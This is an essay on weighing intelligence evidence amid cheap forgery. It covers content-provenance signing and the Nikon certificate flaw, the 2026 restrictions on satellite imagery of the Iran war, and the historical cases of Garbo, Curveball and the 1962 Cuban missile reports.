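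A flag can also mislead. The 3% in the first row assumes that nobody forges videos of real columns. If activists faked one on a fifth of the mornings when the launchers were moving, a flagged video would leave belief at about 12%, close to where it was before any video arrived. Something like this happened in March 2026, when the Tehran Times published before-and-after pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. Strick recounts that the German broadcaster DW traced the site to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that AI had made the "after" picture. Other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack had damaged the base, so an analyst who treated the fake as proof that the base was intact would have been wrong.

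The service should grade a detector as it grades any other source, with a separate grade for each subject, as the Admiralty's officers graded their informants in Brest. The same program might earn a B on studio speech, a D on reposted phone video, and an F on pictures from a satellite that is new to it. To avoid double counting, the service should put the detector's result in a separate report that names the program, the threshold and the kind of material it has been tested on. The service should also check whether a second detector is independent of the first, as it would with a second witness, because two programs trained on the same collection of fakes are likely to miss the same forgery.

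## Proving where a recording came from

Examiners who look for fakes have to keep up with every new generator. The alternative is to document a recording from the moment of capture, so that anyone can later check where it came from. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, by the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, calls detection a passive method and authentication an active one, because the camera or editing program deliberately adds the proof.

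Police forces have long done something similar on paper with a *chain of custody*, a written record of everyone who has held an item, when they held it and what they did to it. According to Starling Lab's *The Post-Photographic Age Is Here. What Does That Mean for Trust?* (2026), people distrusted early photographs too, and societies took decades to develop custody rules and standards for using them as evidence.

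### From the order to the archive

A service that owns a satellite can keep a record of each picture's origin. For example, it could do this for a picture of a launcher road at dusk.

The record of a satellite picture begins with tasking, when an officer orders the picture. The order names the place, the satellite and the time. Orbits are predictable, so staff can calculate whether the satellite could see that place at that time, and from what angle. A forged picture would therefore have to match both an order and a satellite pass. An adversary who knows the schedule would find it easier to hide launchers or set out decoys before the satellite arrives.

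After capture, the satellite sends its raw measurements to a ground station by radio, a step called the downlink. To insert a false file at this step, a forger would have to make the station accept his transmission as the satellite's. If the satellite encrypts its data and marks each transmission with a secret key, he needs the key as well as a transmitter.

Images are more vulnerable to tampering during processing. Software corrects the brightness, removes distortion and fits the picture to a map, so nearly every pixel changes for legitimate reasons and a malicious change can go unnoticed. The best safeguard is to keep the raw data and log each program used, so that a second team can repeat the work and compare results.

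Enhancing an image with AI can mislead analysts even when nobody means to deceive them. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), by Soar Atlas, a platform that hosts and sells satellite pictures, describes a genuine black-and-white image of a burning ship that someone had sharpened and coloured with AI. The software added details the satellite had not recorded, removed the haze and exaggerated the fire. An analyst who estimated the damage from this version would be relying on details the software had made up.

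The last step is the archive, where an intruder or a disloyal employee could replace or add files. The service can guard against this by keeping a separate list of the files' digital fingerprints. Staff should also store exercise imagery apart from real imagery to avoid mistakes like the one in 1979, when test data inside the American missile-warning system caused a false alarm.

The commander usually sees a cropped copy on a briefing slide rather than the archived file, and the copy may have lost its date, position and reference number. The slide should keep the reference number so that his staff can fetch the original.

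### How a device signs a recording

A bystander has no archive or ground station, but his phone can help prove where a recording came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies formed in 2021, publishes a free technical standard for records of a file's origin, called Content Credentials. Suppose the bystander's phone had added one to the launcher video.

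The phone starts by calculating a *hash*, a short string that a fixed formula produces from the file. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters, however long the video. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The phone then writes the hash into a *manifest*, a record that accompanies the video. The manifest can also give the device, the time and sometimes the place.

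The phone then uses a private key, a secret number that should never leave a protected chip, to calculate a code from the manifest. This code is the *signature*. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether that private key produced the signature. The phone also supplies a *certificate*, in which an issuing authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular device or company.

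If a journalist trims the clip in a program that follows the standard, the program adds a second manifest, which lists the trim, refers to the phone's manifest, gives the hash of the new file, and has its own signature. The recipient can then see that the phone made the recording and the program shortened it.

The recipient's software recalculates the file's hash. If the result differs from the hash in the manifest, the file has changed. The software then tests the signature with the public key, which exposes any change to the manifest. It should also check that the certificate came from an authority on a trusted list, and that the authority has not revoked it.

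The trusted list was added later, so that a forger could not certify his own fake. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), issued with the agency's Australian, Canadian and British partners, reports that checking tools once accepted certificates that people had issued to themselves.

Ordinary sharing can break the chain of provenance because many messaging apps compress a video again, which changes the hash, and discard the manifest. The phone video that reached the commander through such an app would probably have no credential even if the phone had signed it, so the service would have to find the bystander and ask for the original.

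*Durable* Content Credentials are meant to survive this. The maker adds an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest, and keeps in a database a visual fingerprint that summarizes how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint changes little when an app compresses the file, so a picture with one small forged detail might also match. An analyst who finds the stored original therefore still has to compare the two pictures.

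### What the agencies advised, and who has adopted signing

In January 2025 guidance for organisations of all kinds, including defence and law enforcement, the NSA and its partners recommended keeping a file's metadata unaltered through intake, storage and distribution, and asking suppliers to do the same. They also recommended storing originals where nobody can overwrite them. Organisations with networks cut off from the internet, as classified networks usually are, would need to copy in the certificates they use to check files.

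The agencies said a credential can help to answer who made a recording, when, where and how, but not why. A signature shows that a particular party made certain claims about the file, but the recipient must still decide whether to believe that party. Signing also does not stop someone from deleting a recording from an archive and so hiding that it existed.

The coalition had more than 200 members when the agencies wrote, including Google, Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI, but they were at very different stages of adoption. Leica had sold a camera with built-in signing since 2023. Nikon followed in August 2025, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale the same summer, sign photos taken with their camera app. Older phones and other models without the feature still produce unsigned files.

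For satellite imagery, the agencies could only suggest that providers consider signing, and thought a software update might one day add signing to satellites already in orbit. In March 2026, Soar Atlas was still advising readers to look for a provider's name or watermark on the picture, both of which a forger can copy.

### How a Nikon camera signed a fake

Nikon launched its Authenticity Service on 27 August 2025 with new software for the Z6III camera. The service was mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Photographers imported a certificate from Nikon's website, and the camera recorded its model, the date and the photographer in a format that Nikon's manual described as difficult to tamper with. Nikon confirmed a fault in the service eight days after the launch.

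Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found a way to use the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode to get around the camera's signature. The mode blends a new shot with one already stored, and the camera did not check that it had taken the stored shot itself. Horshack took a picture with a second Z6III that had no certificate, then used the mode to get his certified camera to sign it.

That first picture was only a photograph of a screenshot, so Horshack then wrote a program to convert any digital image into Nikon's own raw format, as he explains in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. He generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner with Google's Gemini, put the data into a file from the uncertified camera, and had the certified camera sign the result. An online checking tool accepted it. The picture had a crude two-colour tint, which he put down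 to his unfinished colour conversion, so a forger with more time could have removed it.

Nobody had stolen a key or broken the mathematics. The camera had correctly signed an image that its lens had never seen.

Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had a certificate could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's website, which a forger would have had no reason to do.

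About two weeks after confirming the fault, Nikon told registered users in an email, reproduced by Nikon Rumors, that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that credentials already attached to pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The decision removed the proof of origin from genuine pictures as well as from Horshack's picture of a pug.

Revoking a certificate worked only if the recipient's software checked for revocation. The standard's software kit could do this, but Horshack found that the available tools did not do so by default. When he forced the check, his fakes failed verification. heise's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites continued to accept them. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change the default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

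If an intelligence service copies certificates into a closed network once and never updates the list of revoked ones, its analysts could keep accepting forgeries long after the manufacturer has withdrawn its guarantee.

### What a signature adds to the commander's belief

The agencies also warned that a missing credential should not automatically make a recording less trustworthy, since people may omit one for privacy or because their equipment cannot add it. As with any missing record, this advice holds only where few genuine recordings would have carried a credential. With the earlier figures, an unsigned video that nobody has examined brings the commander's belief to 21%. The table assumes that forgers never manage to sign a forged recording.

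| Share of genuine videos from the area that arrive signed | Belief after an unsigned video |
|---|---|
| 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 3% |

Most footage from a war zone is unsigned. People film on whatever phone they have and share through apps that discard credentials, and a witness in occupied territory may have good reason not to attach his identity to a video. The commander is therefore in the top row, where he can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. A press agency that issues signing cameras to all its photographers might be in the bottom row, and an unsigned picture attributed to it should arouse suspicion.

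A valid signature could help him much more. Suppose half the genuine videos from the road are signed and only one forger in a hundred can get a valid signature. A signed video would then raise the commander's belief to 80%. If a flaw like Nikon's let forgers sign half of their videos, a signed video would be no better evidence than the unsigned one he started with, and his belief would be 21%.

The remaining doubt in the 80% case comes mostly from misreading a genuine recording, which no signature prevents. If an adversary drives canvas dummies down the road, a phone will sign an accurate recording of them. Someone can also point a signing phone at a good screen playing a generated video, unless the device can detect this. A phone with its clock set wrong may put the wrong time in the manifest. The signature covers the file and its manifest but not the caption a stranger adds when reposting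 the clip, so a signed video of launchers on an exercise last spring can still appear under yesterday's date. To catch the wrong date, a reader would have to check the manifest and not just look for a tick beside the video.

A hostile service could also add an AI generator's watermark to a genuine video, so that checking tools label it synthetic and the guilty party can dismiss it as fake.

### Buying a second picture

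When the recording has no usable history, the commander's staff can order a satellite picture of the road directly from a commercial operator. They then know who took it, and a forger who made the phone video would have had no chance to prepare a matching file. If pictures from two operators with separate satellites and archives both show the road empty, someone would have had to break into both companies to fake them.

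This check had become routine by the start of 2026. On 2 March, two days into the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, CNN published pictures of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), a magazine account of the episode, reports that much of this early imagery came from one company, Planet Labs, which has more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the world's land every day.

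On 6 March, Planet began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March, it lengthened the delay to two weeks and extended it to all of Iran, saying it feared an enemy might use the pictures to choose targets. In April, it stopped releases indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions, after the US government asked all providers to do so. The hold covered images going back to 9 March, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026).

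Vantor, its main American competitor, was already restricting access, but told CJR that it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger's point that such requests carry weight because the US government is these companies' largest customer. The two firms therefore no longer served as independent checks on each other, even though they had separate satellites. American licences let the government order a company to withhold pictures, but it had never formally used this power, known as *shutter control*. In 2001, it instead bought all the capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

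Security was a legitimate reason for a delay. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that nobody should want adversaries to choose targets from commercial pictures. But he thought two weeks was enough to prevent that, and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' imagery, and Iran had its own sources. Even a two-week delay hampers analysts. The investigator Benjamin Strick said the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike are the most important for checking a claim.

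### Checking the enemy's pictures

During the blackout, the most detailed pictures of damaged American bases came from Iranian media, which had a motive to exaggerate. The Washington Post (2026) checked them against free images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites, and against Planet's images where it could get them. Kelevitch (2026) writes in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the reporters established the locations of 128 Iranian images. They verified 109, set aside 19 because the comparison was inconclusive, and found no sign of manipulation in any of the images. The Iranian images and a separate search of Planet's imagery showed damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

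Many of the pictures deserved a 1 for credibility, even though their source would have earned a poor letter for reliability. An officer who based the number on the letter would have thrown out the best record available.

The method suited large, lasting damage. Free satellite pictures usually show about ten metres of ground per pixel, against 30 centimetres in the best commercial ones. A burnt-out hangar is visible at ten metres per pixel, but a missile launcher covers less than one pixel and may have left before the satellite's next pass. The Post's check could rule out invented hangar damage but might have missed a small addition to a genuine picture. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet pictures would have allowed more precision and full confidence.

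The shortage also made genuine pictures easier to dismiss. In March, Iranian media released an image of a large crater at an air base in the United Arab Emirates, and many people called it fake. Soar Atlas compared it with a picture from Airbus, the European manufacturer and satellite operator, and found the same damage. Without the Airbus picture, people could have kept dismissing the image as AI-generated.

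Access to satellite images returned slowly. *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), a Russian-language report from July, describes how Planet reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. By October, the areas without high-resolution pictures had shrunk considerably, according to the imagery reseller Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*. Planet had still only partly restored access when Ballinger wrote in November. Investigators can use the archive to establish what happened in the spring, but it reopened too late to inform decisions made in April.

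A service that relies on commercial satellite pictures needs suppliers under more than one government. In 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial imagery that Washington had paid for. During the 2026 war, reporters bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and Bellingcat mapped damage with European radar satellites, which work through smoke and cloud. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that Chinese companies soon offered pictures of the places American firms had stopped showing. But those companies answer to a government with its own interests in the war, and Washington can also influence European supply. Kelevitch reports that by July, European export controls had delayed imagery of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request.

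Pictures with different companies' names on them may come from the same satellite. The image of the burning ship that Soar Atlas traced came from Vantor, but someone had replaced Vantor's watermark with that of MizarVision, a Chinese company. An analyst who had both versions and trusted the watermarks would have counted one photograph as confirmation from two companies.

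## How deceivers earn good grades: D-Day and Curveball

A source gets a good reliability letter mainly by sending reports that prove true. In *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker describes how an adversary can exploit this by flooding analysts with true but low-value intelligence, so that they trust the source when it sends a single harmful falsehood.

A perfect record can count against a source. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest agent gets 80% of his reports right, while a controlled agent gets 95% right because his controllers know the answers. The controlled agent is then 31 times as likely as the honest one to get twenty reports in a row right. After seeing such a record, a service that had put the chance of enemy control at 5% should raise it to 62%. If the controllers include as many mistakes as an honest agent would make, the record is no evidence either way.

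A grader could count only past reports as important as the new one, but Tucker points out that there are usually too few of these to give a meaningful percentage.

### How Garbo built his record

The best-known agent of this kind was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British codenamed Garbo. According to *Agent GARBO*, a history by MI5, Britain's Security Service, he offered to spy for the British three times in 1941, and they turned him away. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi on his way to London. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his "London" reports there using a guidebook, some reference works and a few magazines. In one he claimed that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine", a mistake his German controllers did not notice.

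In April 1942, the British brought Garbo to London, where he worked with a Spanish-speaking officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944, the two men had invented 27 sub-agents, among them a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist in Swansea, and given each a life story. They wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words. German intelligence in Spain received so much from this network that it stopped trying to send other agents to Britain. Those agents might have contradicted Garbo.

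The British earned Garbo a good grade with a letter about Operation Torch, the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. In it, one of his invented agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was accurate, and the airmail postmark proved that Garbo had sent it well before the landings, but the British had timed the letter to arrive too late to be useful. His German controllers replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports "were magnificent".

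On the Admiralty scales, the letter deserved a 1 because events had confirmed it. That did not settle whether it should also raise Garbo's reliability grade. A German grader could have asked whether the British had lost anything by the letter, and they had not.

### What the Germans saw in 1944

In January 1944, the Germans told Garbo that they expected an invasion and were relying on him for news of it. The Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further north, in the Pas de Calais. Their deception plan, Operation Fortitude, centred on an army group in Kent and Essex under General George Patton, with eleven divisions that did not exist. Garbo and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages between January and the landings, and Madrid passed his reports on to Berlin. The British mostly sent snippets and left the Germans to piece them together.

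Other evidence seemed to support him. Allied radio operators imitated the signals of the missing divisions, and crews set out dummy landing craft in the harbours of eastern England, where German pilots might photograph them. A German analyst could find the same army group in agents' reports, intercepted signals and aerial photographs, all of which came from the same Allied planners.

Even the agents' reports looked independent. Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft* names two other double agents who helped build up the false forces, Brutus and Tate. Brutus reported to German intelligence in Paris, Tate to Hamburg and Garbo to Madrid, so Berlin would have received similar news through three of its own offices. A German map of 15 May 1944, later captured in Italy, showed most Allied forces in the east of Britain, and most of the British units on it were imaginary. *Dummy landing craft*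 credits those units to the mass of detail the double agents had supplied over fifteen months, which suggests that the radio traffic and the dummies played a smaller part.

The British then let Garbo warn the Germans of the real landings, too late for the warning to matter. On 5 June, he told Madrid to listen for an urgent message at three the next morning. He planned to report that troops in a camp at Southampton had received their embarkation kit, including vomit bags. The German operator did not come on the air. Garbo complained bitterly of the negligence, and German intelligence thought more highly of him when it realised what it had missed.

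On 9 June, three days after the landings, he sent the lie that all this had prepared the Germans to believe. He reported that Patton's army group had not moved and that Normandy was a "large scale diversionary operation" (quoted by The Local from the released files) meant to draw German reserves away from the Pas de Calais.

The Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, their commander in the west, rejected General Rommel's proposal to move divisions from there to Normandy. It is hard to say how much of this was Garbo's doing, because Hitler had expected a landing near Calais all along. Garbo was confirming what the Germans already believed, which is easier than changing their minds.

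On 29 July, the Germans told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross. Seven weeks earlier he had predicted a second landing, which never came. His only important forecast was already looking doubtful, but the Germans still trusted him because of his record of accurate minor reports.

The Allies could also see how the Germans judged his reports. They intercepted and deciphered the German version of his message of 9 June, which, according to Google Arts & Culture, showed them that the German High Command had accepted the deception. Knowing which lies have worked can help a deceiver make later ones more convincing.

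### How Curveball went ungraded

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and had no intelligence service behind him. From early 2000 he told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile production units. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such programme. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that both major official American inquiries, by the Silberman-Robb Commission and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, traced the claim mainly to him.

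German officers debriefed Curveball and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handled human sources. The service sent almost 100 of his reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball. They said that he refused to speak to Americans and, several times, that he did not speak English. An American official on loan to the CIA did meet him once, in May 2000, to look for signs that he had been exposed to a germ agent, as he claimed. The test was inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

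Defense HUMINT did not try to check whether Curveball was reliable. Its officials regarded it as a "conduit" and thought that validating a source was the analysts' job. In their view, if analysts believed the information, they had validated the source. The analysts found the reports detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they expected of Iraq. Curveball's reliability was thus inferred from the credibility of his reports, whereas officers in the army exercises of 1968 seem often to have chosen the number for credibility to match the letter for reliability. A trained engineer can give detailed, technically accurate reports without having seen a mobile laboratory.

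Curveball should have been graded F, and there were several reasons to consider a worse grade. By early 2001, the Germans were describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002, another allied service, which was inclined to believe much of what he said, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up, but that the German service would deny saying so. The division chief assumed that the case against Iraq had plenty of other support.

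The dispute came to a head at a meeting on 19 December 2002, when a CIA officer from the division that dealt with the Germans argued against relying on Curveball. She said the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The CIA's biological weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst. In a memo the next day, he listed reasons for believing Curveball, including that American contractors had copied the design he described and found that it worked, though this showed only that such a laboratory was possible.

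Officials later disagreed about how much of this doubt reached the top of the CIA. Its director, George Tenet, said he heard nothing of it until after the war's main fighting.

### A known fabricator as a second source

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq's weapons and attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. This was true only in the sense that four people had mentioned the laboratories.

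| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA recalled them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | He took it back in October 2003 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1, in early 2002 | DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | His report also proved problematic |

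The third row is the strangest, because DIA had identified the fabricator five months before the estimate. The CIA and a foreign service had judged him a liar soon after his first interview, and DIA sent out a notice saying so, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. To know that the report was unreliable, an analyst had to remember the notice and realise that the report came from that man, which its text might not reveal. By July 2002, analysts were using the report again, and it reached both the October estimate and the American case to the United Nations in February 2003. A DIA official who knew of the notice attended two meetings to check that case, but did not know that it used the fabricator's material.

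Nikon's camera certificates later failed in a similar way, when the company revoked them but checking tools did not check for the revocation. After the Iraq war, DIA began to reissue a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached. But American agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers had used which reports, so they could withdraw a report without finding every judgement based on it.

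The word "credible" caused trouble too. The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed credible, apparently meaning that what he said was technically plausible. A reader outside the agencies would take it as a judgement of the man. The two-character code, despite its faults, would have required a letter for his reliability as well as a number for the credibility of what he said.

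In March 2004, the Germans finally let the CIA question him. The interviewers pointed out that satellite pictures of one site showed a six-foot wall where he said the trailers drove in and out, and he could not explain it. Travel records had already shown that he was out of Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident there. The CIA concluded that he had probably lied to win permanent asylum and found no evidence that any organisation had directed him.

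American analysts had known about the wall since 2001. They had suggested that it might be a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to fool the satellites.

### A checklist for deception

American analysts had therefore considered deception, but mostly the possibility that Saddam Hussein's government was hiding its weapons. When satellites did not find the laboratories, they took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. They treated other evidence the same way, which made their theory hard to correct. The US Army's ground intelligence centre dismissed Iraq's explanation that some aluminium tubes were for rockets as "a poorly disguised cover story", although the explanation was probably true.

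The CIA's guide to analytic methods, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), covers deception as part of a general check on the quality of information. An American military training handbook has a separate checklist with four headings: motive, opportunity and means; the opponent's past practice; how easily he could manipulate the sources; and the evaluation of the evidence. The checklist is meant to keep an analyst who suspects deception from distrusting everything at once.

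For the phone video of launchers on the border road, the questions might run as follows.

| Heading | Questions about the launcher video |
|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Would the neighbouring state gain if the commander moved his forces to this border? Could it expect his service to find the clip? |
| Past practice | Has it planted videos or staged columns before, and did it do so ahead of an attack somewhere else? |
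| Manipulability of sources | Could it control the account, the ally's "local contact", or what the satellite sees on the road? |
| Evaluation of evidence | Does anything the neighbour cannot control agree with the video? What would a real column have caused that nobody has reported? |

The answers change the estimate of how likely a forgery is, and so how much the video should count as evidence, without anyone having to look at it again. The commander's 21% belief in the launchers assumed a 25% chance that someone was running a deception campaign. If the neighbour has nothing to gain and no history of forgery, his staff might lower that chance to 5%, which would raise his belief to about 53%. If the neighbour staged a similar scare last spring, they might raise it to 50%, which would lower his belief to about 12%.

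Cheap software has made it much less useful to ask who had the means to forge a clip. Opportunity still narrows the list of suspects, because the forger has to get the clip in front of the right people.

The checklist also has a gap that would have mattered in 2002. Its first question is about a *foreign actor* with a motive to deceive. An analyst who asked it about Iraq would have thought of the Iraqi government, but Curveball was one man who wanted to stay in Germany. For any human source or anonymous account, the analyst should also ask what the person gains from being believed. The CIA officer who opposed using Curveball had noticed that Curveball was more helpful when he needed assistance with resettlement.

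The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a different guide with the same title, warns that rating all of a source's reports alike can lead to an intelligence failure. It advises analysts to finish judging the information before they consider who sent it. If considering the source then changes their opinion, they should be able to explain why. An analyst who did this with Garbo's message of 9 June would have had to ask what besides Garbo's reputation supported its claim of a second landing. The guide also recommends looking for deception while checking the source, the information and its relevance, since analysts who leave it for a separate review tend to understand the evidence less well.

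### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with every reasonable explanation as a column and each item of evidence as a row, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. He prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, and tests how far the result depends on a few critical items. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer notes that deception will often be one of the explanations listed.

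| Evidence | The launchers are moving | The lorries carry bridge sections | The neighbour forged the video and the road is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone video | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Four more accounts post the same column | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Radar detects a column | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The first two rows do not help the commander choose, however vivid the videos are. Radar is evidence against the forgery, but he still needs an image sharp enough to tell a launcher from a bridge section.

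The deception column works only because it is specific. If it read "someone is deceiving us", radar would be consistent with it too, since a deceiver might have sent dummies down the road. No evidence ever counts against a vague deception hypothesis, so it would always have the fewest inconsistencies. An analyst who includes deception should write down who is doing it, how, and what he would expect to see if he were wrong.

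The method's test of critical items would have been useful in December 2002. The official who sided with Curveball's defender knew that without Curveball, the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons would rest on one other human source, "but not much more".

It is doubtful that analysis of competing hypotheses improves judgement in general. Heuer calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, but later trials do not support that claim. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with untrained analysts from the same group. Each of the 50 analysts weighed 12 items of evidence for four hypotheses. Those who used the method gave less coherent probabilities and were marginally less accurate.

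The same analysts' written notes suggest why. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that the trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and that most of them counted the evidence for a hypothesis as well as the evidence against it. They were also less likely than the untrained analysts to use the background rates they were given, which in the launcher case would mean ignoring the 10% the commander started with. Four-fifths of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table unprompted, so the trial mostly tested Heuer's scoring rule and the training. The table itself may still help, but in a separate trial with 191 law students, those who learned the method judged a suspect's guilt much as the others did.

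Listing deception as a hypothesis may still be worthwhile. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier trials used numerical evidence that was supposed to be perfectly accurate, so participants didn't have to allow for a lying source. But the trials are good reason not to trust the final tally. An unweighted count of inconsistent items treats weak objections like strong ones. Counting also encourages the analyst to consider each row separately, so five clips by one forger can look like five independent findings. The analyst would do better to use the table to decide what to collect next and Bayes' rule to estimate the probabilities.

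### What cheap forgery changes

In 1944, it took a government at war to make agents, radio signals and photographs agree on the same false army. MI5 found it enormously complex to keep even the invented agents consistent with each other and with what the Germans already knew. One person could now generate a phone video of a missile column, a recording of two officers discussing it, a satellite picture of the same road and a local news report, and make them agree on every detail. Tucker describes adversaries who already bombard analysts and the public with equally unreliable sources that appear to corroborate each other.

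A good record has also become easier to build. An account could repost genuine footage of a war for six months, be right nearly every time, and reveal nothing its controller wanted to keep secret. A service that graded such accounts by their accuracy would give it a B. The grader should ask whether the account has ever been the first to report something its supposed enemies wanted to hide, and early enough for anyone to act on it. Garbo's letter about Torch would have failed that test because it arrived too late.

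Forgers can also learn from their mistakes more easily than most wartime deceivers could. When journalists explain why a clip is fake, they help the public but also tell the forger what to correct.

The commander's staff can therefore ask how hard each supporting item would have been to fake. Someone might forge five matching clips in an afternoon, but faking a column of vehicles on the commander's own radar still requires breaking into the radar system or putting real vehicles on the road.

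The staff can also ask questions that a deceiver has not prepared for. If the person behind the account says he lives beside the road, they can ask him about something their own drone can see but no map or news report mentions, such as which field beside the road flooded this week. A wrong answer would count against him, while a right one would show only that he, or someone working with him, had been there. The CIA had such a question for Curveball from 2001, when it learned of the wall, but nobody from the agency could ask him until 2004.

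## Checking and publishing photographs: Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962, CIA officers showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Four weeks earlier, the American intelligence agencies had judged such missiles unlikely. Kennedy and his advisers accepted the photographs within a day, after close questioning. They then had to persuade allied governments, newspapers and the United Nations, which had not taken the pictures and mostly could not interpret them.

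### Screening the reports from Cuba

Soviet ships began carrying arms to Fidel Castro's government in unprecedented numbers in late July 1962. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a joint estimate of 19 September from which no agency dissented, concluded that the weapons were mainly meant to protect Castro from an American attack. The agencies thought that basing nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy. As far as they knew, the Soviet Union had never put such weapons even in its satellite states, and they thought it would expect a dangerous American reaction.

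The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed in cables from his honeymoon on the French Riviera, which Lehman (1962) quotes in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, the agency's internal review. McCone could not see why the Soviets would build such costly air defences unless they wanted to keep American aircraft from seeing something, such as medium-range missiles. He was right about the missiles, but his evidence was weaker than it now looks. The Soviet Union was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, so their arrival in Cuba did not show that the Soviets were hiding anything there. Lehman instead faults the estimate for giving too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites.

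The analysts had good reason to distrust witnesses. Lehman counted 211 intelligence reports of missiles or related activity in Cuba before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. Several hundred reports had described weapons of every kind, including intercontinental missiles, before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any weapons.

From February 1962, interrogators at a centre in Opa Locka, near Miami, questioned Cuban refugees. CIA analysts passed any claim that a camera could test to the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which compared it with aerial photographs. Between the end of May and early October, NPIC published its findings on 138 reports. Of these, 135 either did not concern missiles or fitted the anti-aircraft and coastal missiles NPIC already knew about. Photographs contradicted the other three. In mid-August, the CIA told its analysts to publish nothing about missile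 bases until NPIC had checked it.

This screening removed many errors, but it treated two different kinds of report alike. Under the August rule, a report could not be published if NPIC's pictures showed nothing at the reported place, or if NPIC had no recent pictures of it. On the Admiralty scales, the first result would justify a 5 and the second a 6.

An innocent explanation could also lead analysts to misread later evidence. After refugees' reports in late August, analysts marked four farms near Sagua la Grande as suspected missile sites. An aircraft photographed an anti-aircraft site nearby, and the analysts changed the entry to match. The Soviets did build a ballistic missile site in the area, but Lehman notes that the analysts might have mistaken any later report of ballistic missiles there for more news of the anti-aircraft site.

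Critics of the CIA's agents have counted about 3,500 inaccurate missile reports from 1961 and 1962. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, replies that many were accurate sightings of smaller missiles. Analysts were also right to reject every report of ballistic missiles from before about 8 September 1962, because none had reached the island yet. After that date, such reports deserved much more belief, but nobody in Washington knew that the missiles had arrived.

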